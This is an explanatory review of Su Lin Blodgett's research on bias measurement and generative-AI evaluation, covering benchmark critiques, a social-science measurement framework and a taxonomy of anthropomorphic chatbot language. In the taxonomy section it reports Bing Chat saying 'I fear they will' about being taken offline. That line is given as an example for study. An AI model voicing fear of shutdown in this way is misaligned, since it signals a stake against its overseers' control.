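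The dissertation examines a popular method for "debiasing" word embeddings in the same way. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had tested embeddings with analogies, and crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 to be gender stereotypes before debiasing and 6% after. But the analogy test doesn't allow an answer that repeats a word from the question. If "he" corresponds to "doctor", the embedding's closest match for "she" is also "doctor", and the test returns "nurse" only because its rules exclude "doctor".

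Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg also found that debiasing looked weaker by another measure, since "nurse" was now equally far from "he" and "she" but still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Blodgett concludes that a method can reduce one harm according to one measurement, but that no method can be said to "debias" in general.

### Stereotype benchmarks

Developers often rely on benchmarks, ready-made sets of test items that they can run on any model. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four that are intended to measure stereotyping: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. The first two test language models, and the other two test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", "her" refers to the doctor, and a system that picks the nurse may be following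 a stereotype. The benchmarks consist of pairs of contrasting sentences and use a score to summarise the system's behaviour.

Blodgett and colleagues found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about stereotypes. For example, the idea that women are caring is a stereotype if the term covers any widely held belief about a group, but it may not be if the belief has to be negative. Two benchmarks that define the term differently can therefore give the same model different scores without either being wrong.

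A single test item can have this problem. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) discuss a test of "ethnic bias" in which a model fills in the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates". The test counts a model as biased if it favours some countries over others, for example Somalia over Austria. But Austria is landlocked, so by this definition an unbiased model would have to disregard geography. One could instead compare only countries with similar coastlines and histories, or check whether the difference between Somalia and Austria stays the same when "pirates" is replaced with a neutral word such as "seamen". These definitions of bias can give different results for the same model, and the test sentence doesn't show which definition is right.

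### Why Blodgett rejects "de-bias"

In a 2021 episode of the Radical AI podcast, *Defining Bias with Su Lin Blodgett*, Blodgett said that there is no single definition of bias and that the field doesn't need one, but that it does need more precise words for the different problems. Treating bias as one thing to remove may also make developers complacent and draw attention away from what happens to people. Blodgett's example was speech recognition in cars, which tends to work less well for women. One proposed solution was to train female drivers to speak louder.

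AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) introduces the second interview as a discussion of "why AI can never be de-biased". In The Good Robot's *Creating Just Language Technologies with Su Lin Blodgett*, Blodgett says the term misleads because "it suggests that you can fully remove bias, which is not possible".

In an example from both interviews, some people see nothing hateful in the phrase "all lives matter", while others hear an attempt to shut down anti-racist speech. A moderation system has to keep the phrase or remove it, and neither choice is neutral. Developers can make a model repeat fewer stereotypes about women's jobs, for example, and check that they have succeeded, but they can't certify it as free of bias.

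Blodgett also warned against extending methods built for gender to other groups. A developer can balance English training data by swapping "he" and "she", though even this assumes there are only two genders. English has no pronouns for race or disability, so researchers use names or descriptions instead, which are much more loosely linked to a group. The sentiment test has this weakness too.

### Objections to the critique

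A developer who has to release a model next month needs numbers that an analysis of language and injustice won't provide. Blodgett largely accepts this constraint, and said in The Good Robot interview that practitioners don't have unlimited time and that researchers should make ethical work easier for them, including by providing benchmarks. But whoever publishes a benchmark should be clear about what it can diagnose. Blodgett argued that precision makes testing easier, because "bias" gives a tester little to look for, while "occupational gender stereotyping" suggests a test. This is a good answer when a suitable test exists, but otherwise the developer still has to decide whether to use a poor measurement or go without one.

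A second objection is that imperfect tests still catch faults. Blodgett's own work supports this, since TwitterAAE used a rough proxy and still exposed real failures. The survey also credits the papers it criticises with "vital groundwork". Problems arise when people use the scores to compare models or declare them safe. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports that choices such as the set of prompts and the metric can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same model. Of the 90 prompt-based tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed, 61 examined only a general-purpose language model, apart from any particular use. The reviewers knew of no study that clearly connected such results to a model's behaviour once people used it to generate text. A bad score is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but passing these tests is weak evidence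 that a product is harmless.

The critique's demands may also be excessive, though some are easy to meet. Someone testing for job stereotypes may want a model to reflect the real share of women in each occupation, or to show no link between gender and occupation. Either aim is defensible and can be stated in a sentence. Yet in 22% of the tests they reviewed, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not tell how a good model should behave, and in 11% they could not tell which bias the test was for. They called the latter "disappointing", since this had been the survey's central message. Blodgett is one of the review's four authors, so it is not an independent assessment of the critique.

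Other demands are much harder to meet. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett and her coauthors argue that technical work on racial bias will remain incomplete unless it dismantles the social conditions behind that bias, including the power of technologists over racialized communities. No team that builds a test can do that, and the survey gives no way to tell when a team has done enough, so the objection seems right here. But a researcher can accept the demand for clear definitions without accepting this larger one.

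### Research since the survey

By the time of the Good Robot interview, Blodgett was "cautiously optimistic" and thought the field was moving slowly towards more critical work. Almost three years later, Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers published in 2025 about how language models handle different cultures. Bhandari used questions similar to those in the 2020 critique and reached a similar conclusion, that researchers still often fail to define bias concretely, identify whom it affects or explain why it is harmful.

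Bhandari's summaries of the individual papers are more encouraging than that conclusion. Many of the papers name a community that could be harmed, and several involved native speakers or other members of those communities. One exception measures how strongly models favour Western names and things over Arab ones without explaining why this is harmful or how it affects users. Bhandari worked alone and picked papers for their relevance until there were enough to analyse, so the sample is not evidence of how common either kind of paper is.

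One of the 20 measures an allocational harm, which only four of the 146 papers in the 2020 survey had attempted. The study tested language models on transcripts of job interviews with Indian and British applicants. The models scored the Indian applicants lower because of how they spoke, but changing the names alone made no difference, so a test that only swapped names would have missed the bias.

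## Research at Microsoft on evaluating generative AI

At Microsoft, Blodgett's research widened from bias to the general problem that tests, including tests of bias, can measure the wrong thing. A benchmark for mathematical reasoning, for example, may partly measure how often certain numbers appeared in the training data. On a personal website, Blodgett describes the recent work as addressing "principled evaluation and measurement", particularly of what generative AI can do, how it behaves and how it affects people.

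Blodgett is usually one of five to ten authors on the generative AI papers in the same website's *publications* list, and a position paper on measurement has 20 authors.

### How developers judge generated text

There are many good ways to summarise an article, so a developer can't simply mark a program's summary against an answer key. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) asked people who build or study text generators how they evaluate the output. Kaitlyn Zhou, then an intern, led the study. The team interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations, then surveyed 61 people about the themes from the interviews.

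Some interviewees did not separate the quality they wanted from the score they used to measure it. One wanted a good text generator and had made sure that its perplexity matched that of the best existing systems. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A model can predict text well and still write things that are no use to a reader.

In the survey, 85% of respondents always or often used automatic metrics, and 57% always or often used metrics that researchers had developed for a different task. An example is BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a human one by counting matching words and phrases. Just over half thought it was good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible.

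Most respondents also used human judgement, which could mean anything from paying crowdworkers to reading the texts themselves. Of those who used crowdworkers, 47% always or often did so only for models that had already scored well on automatic metrics. A model that readers would have preferred could therefore be ruled out before anyone read its output. While 77% regularly read generated texts themselves, only 38% of that group usually followed a formal method.

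Only 30% of respondents systematically tested for toxic language and 20% for other problems of fairness and inclusion, while 37% thought their project had no adverse impacts. About half believed that generated text should follow standard grammar rules. Zhou and colleagues point out that this belief can lead evaluators to penalize AAL twice if they take "grammatical" to mean MUSE and then treat "fluent" as the same thing.

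The team recruited partly through its own contacts, and most respondents were researchers. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so the percentages are a poor guide to current practice.

More than half of the respondents wanted systems to be neutral, but people disagree about what that requires. In a 2024 study led by Lucy Li, researchers varied the names, roles, locations, dialect and style in the input to text generators and examined how people expected the systems to respond. According to the summary on Mila's page, some people expected the same behaviour for everyone, while others expected systems to adapt to the user. For example, a chatbot that answers AAL in AAL may seem considerate to one person and presumptuous to another. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a system should do before they can measure which response is better.

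### The four levels of measurement

Hanna Wallach led *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The framework divides measurement into four levels. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
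|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people may understand by the concept | All ideas of what demeans any group |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that says what to observe | Counts of specified language patterns aimed at three chosen groups |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the values | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts |
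| Measurements | The resulting values | A score of 2 for one chatbot reply |

To get from the first level to the second, Wallach and colleagues choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities as the groups. They take a definition from Blodgett's 2021 work, which covers text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too vague to use for counting, because two readers could disagree about what threatens dignity. So they use research on language and prejudice to find observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. For each pattern, a variable called an indicator records how often it occurs. The amount of demeaning text is the sum of the indicators.

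The third level requires practical choices, including who will annotate the replies. Sociolinguists may be best at spotting the patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find ambiguities. If a chatbot writes that workers over 40 are "dead weight" and "a disease", the reply scores 2 because the first phrase equates the group with an object and the second with an illness. To draw conclusions about the chatbot as a whole, the researchers also need a suitable sample of its replies.

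In a shorter workshop version from 2024, Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers appear to "jump straight" from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two of the stereotype benchmarks that Blodgett had examined in 2021, are examples. Their creators defined stereotypes broadly and asked crowdworkers to help produce the test items, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If their decisions differed, the final score mixes several concepts that nobody can identify from the score alone.

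Skipping the second level also makes it harder for outsiders to object. A disabled person reading the list of demeaning patterns might notice that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", and could point this out without any technical knowledge. Without a written list, the same omission would be hidden in the annotators' habits or a classifier's training data.

Faults also become harder to trace, because human annotators and a classifier that work from different definitions can give very different scores even when both are doing the job well. If they look for the same patterns, such a gap means that at least one of them is doing it badly.

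The framework also applies to capabilities. The MATH benchmark paper describes mathematical reasoning in terms of problem-solving, while the FrontierMath paper focuses on what AI might contribute to research. A high score on either benchmark can reflect real skill, but the two scores measure different things. Researchers who test whether a model repeats its training data also have to decide what counts as repetition, such as whether 30 matching tokens (words or parts of words) are enough and whether to include translations. Their answers can affect disputes about copyright and privacy.

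Wallach and colleagues also respond to objections they had heard in conversation. Some developers said that existing evaluations work well enough. The authors reply that the flaws in these evaluations matter more as companies use AI systems in more real settings. Other developers said they already checked their tests against labelled data, but the authors reply that the people who made the labels may have relied on the same unclear concept. Others said they had no time to consult social scientists. The authors say that developers can use the framework without them, though consulting them is wise when the stakes are high.

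These are reasonable replies, but the framework cannot determine which definition a developer should choose. A company could write down a very narrow definition of demeaning text, measure it accurately and miss most of what users find demeaning, although critics could at least see that the definition was narrow. The authors also admit that there is no definitive point at which a measurement becomes valid enough, and that better measurements will not necessarily lead to better systems.

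### Valid tests and usable tests

Emma Harvey, another Microsoft intern, led a study of whether existing tests help the people who evaluate products. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). Six worked at big technology companies, and all 12 worked on systems built with large language models or on moderation tools for them. The interviews took place between June and August 2024 and covered public datasets, benchmarks and other tools for measuring representational harms.

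No tool was used by more than one or two of the 12 participants, and all of them had found at least some tools unusable. Participants commonly questioned the tools' validity. One had looked at a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained gender words. Others found examples with wrong labels, which made them distrust the rest. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmarks or datasets, because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

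All 12 participants had also rejected tools that did not fit their product. One team needed tests for workplace situations but found that the available ones dealt with ordinary chat. Some participants did not know what to do with a result. One said "you end up with a number" and have to decide when it becomes a problem. Some gave low priority to harms they had no clear way of reducing.

Practitioners might not use a test even if it was valid and relevant. Some companies could not send customer data to an outside tool, or could not use a dataset because of its licence. Some practitioners had no time to search for tests, so they made their own. One worked at a company that wanted a list of "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything", which large benchmarks do not readily supply.

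Harvey and colleagues draw on pragmatic measurement, an approach from health research that aims for measures people can use in practice. They recommend that designers publish typical scores for known datasets and explain, for example, what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8. They also recommend making tests modular and easy to modify, so that a company can replace the examples with its own data and run the test on its own computers. A clear definition also helps here, because the user can change the examples and still know what the test should measure.

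This would remove some of the obstacles, but not the conflict between validity and convenience. Harvey and colleagues insist that users, some of whom lacked the time even to look for a test, check validity again whenever they adapt one. The authors recommend that designers supply code and guidance for these checks, and say that employers and regulators must also help. They also warn against choosing a method mainly because it works at scale. A blocklist is easy to run on millions of messages, but it also blocks people who have reclaimed a slur for their own group.

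The researchers had trouble recruiting participants and interviewed only one of the 73 strangers they emailed. People who had struggled with public tools may have been more willing to talk. Several of the researchers had faced the same problems in their own jobs. The interviews are good evidence of the problems people run into, but they cannot show how common those problems are.

### Systems that seem human

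Some behaviours are hard to measure because people lack words for them. Someone who says a chatbot seems too human may be thinking of its claims to have feelings, its friendly tone or its supposed memories. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish such cases. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. Alicia DeVrio led the work, with Olteanu and Blodgett as joint mentors.

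The team collected 395 exchanges from 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts. Each exchange consisted of one user message and the system's reply. In every case, someone had described the system as human-like or the interaction as harmful. At least two researchers annotated each reply. The team kept adding sources until it found no new kinds of expression.

The final taxonomy has 19 types of expression. One is expressions of vulnerability, as when Microsoft's Bing Chat produced "I fear they will" about being taken offline. Another is expressions of embodiment, as when Google's Bard called a fragrance "really a pleasure to experience". Less dramatic phrases also count, such as a refusal that begins "I understand your interest", which suggests a capacity to understand.

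The taxonomy can help a developer find these expressions, but not decide which to remove. For instance, "I'm not sure" may stop a user from trusting a wrong answer, but it may also increase trust in the system's other answers by suggesting that the system is a good judge of its own limits.

A more basic difficulty is that all language is human. People normally use language because they have something to communicate, so any fluent reply can suggest a mind behind it, even without the word "I". DeVrio and colleagues therefore draw no firm line between human-like and other text. They also worry that such a line could affect how people see one another. For example, if developers treated emotional warmth as a sign of humanity, people who show little emotion would seem less human.

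Myra Cheng led a companion study, *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), on how developers could make system outputs less human-like. Crowdworkers edited outputs for this purpose, and the researchers combined the edits with ideas from earlier papers into an inventory of possible interventions. According to the summary on Mila's page, scholars worry about over-reliance and emotional dependence. An edit can make a reply sound more mechanical without reducing either harm, so researchers would have to test the effect on users separately. The paper provides a framework for comparing interventions and judging their effectiveness.

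Olteanu led another paper, co-written with Blodgett and others, on what they call "AI automatons", systems designed to resemble people. Examples include systems that answer surveys in place of real people or produce creative work in a particular person's style.

### How people use generative AI

A company may test a model's mathematics thoroughly even though most of its users want help with emails. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines what is known about actual use. The team, led by Agathe Balayn of Microsoft Research, first studied 40 documents from companies, governments, researchers and others. They identified seven things a report can cover: who uses which system, where, when, what for, why and how. They also distinguished actual use from currently possible use and predicted future use.

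The team then applied this scheme to 111 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the research institute AI2. When the documents dealt with what people do with a system, and why and how they do it, they covered potential use about twice as often as actual use (80% against 39%). A third of the documents gave no method. None of the 111 reported on unintentionally harmful use by ordinary users, although several discussed deliberate misuse.

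Some conclusions went further than the data. Anthropic called startups the main early adopters of its coding tool Claude Code after estimating that 33% of conversations served startup work and 13% served large companies, but the data did not include the size of any user's employer. Google reported that its NotebookLM was available in more than 200 countries and territories, which readers might mistake for a sign of how many people use it.

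Balayn and colleagues argue that such documents together give an impression of universal adoption that may discourage criticism and regulation. Their evidence does not show that adoption is low, because generative AI can be very popular even if companies describe its use badly. Three of the five authors worked for Microsoft, one of the companies they studied, and the team found that Microsoft tended to share more than some of the others. They published their annotations, so other researchers can check this finding.

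Records of conversations show what users typed but rarely why, so other recent papers study users directly. Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang led one on what writers and readers consider authentic when AI has helped with a text. Shalaleh Rismani led *From Use to Oversight* (2026), on how people's mental models of AI writing assistants (their ideas of how the software works) influence their behaviour and the resulting text. Blodgett's 2026 study with Mittal and Liao, on learning with ChatGPT and Google Search, belongs to the same line of research.

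### Rigour and claims about AI

Olteanu led *Rigor in AI* (2025), a position paper with Blodgett as second author. The ten authors argue that AI researchers usually think of rigour as the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods. They propose a broader view of this methodological rigour and add five other kinds. The table pairs each kind with a possible lapse drawn from Blodgett's other research.

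| Kind of rigour | What it concerns | Possible lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological | Whether the methods are sound | Using a translation metric for another task without checking that it works there |
| Epistemic | What background knowledge guides the choice of problem | Studying software's treatment of AAL without reading about attitudes to its speakers |
| Normative | How norms and beliefs influence the work | Assuming that MUSE is neutral |
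| Conceptual | How clearly the researchers define their concepts | Scoring stereotypes without saying what counts as one |
| Reporting | What the researchers report, and how | Publishing figures on use without a method |
| Interpretative | How well the evidence supports the conclusions | Inferring the size of a user's employer from the topic of a conversation |

According to the abstract on Mila's page, the narrow view has contributed to several problems, including "overblown claims about AI capabilities". For example, if a team runs a benchmark correctly but then claims that a model can do a job when the benchmark included none of that job's tasks, a reviewer who checks only the calculations will not catch the error.

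Commercial motives probably matter at least as much, and a company that wants to impress customers may not care what researchers mean by rigour. Blodgett has also criticised this side of the industry, in *The predatory fantasy of worker empowerment in AI marketing*, a 2025 workshop paper led by Justine Zhang. A badly designed benchmark can overstate a model's abilities, but it can also miss something the model does well, so the case for broader rigour doesn't depend on whether current systems are weak or strong.
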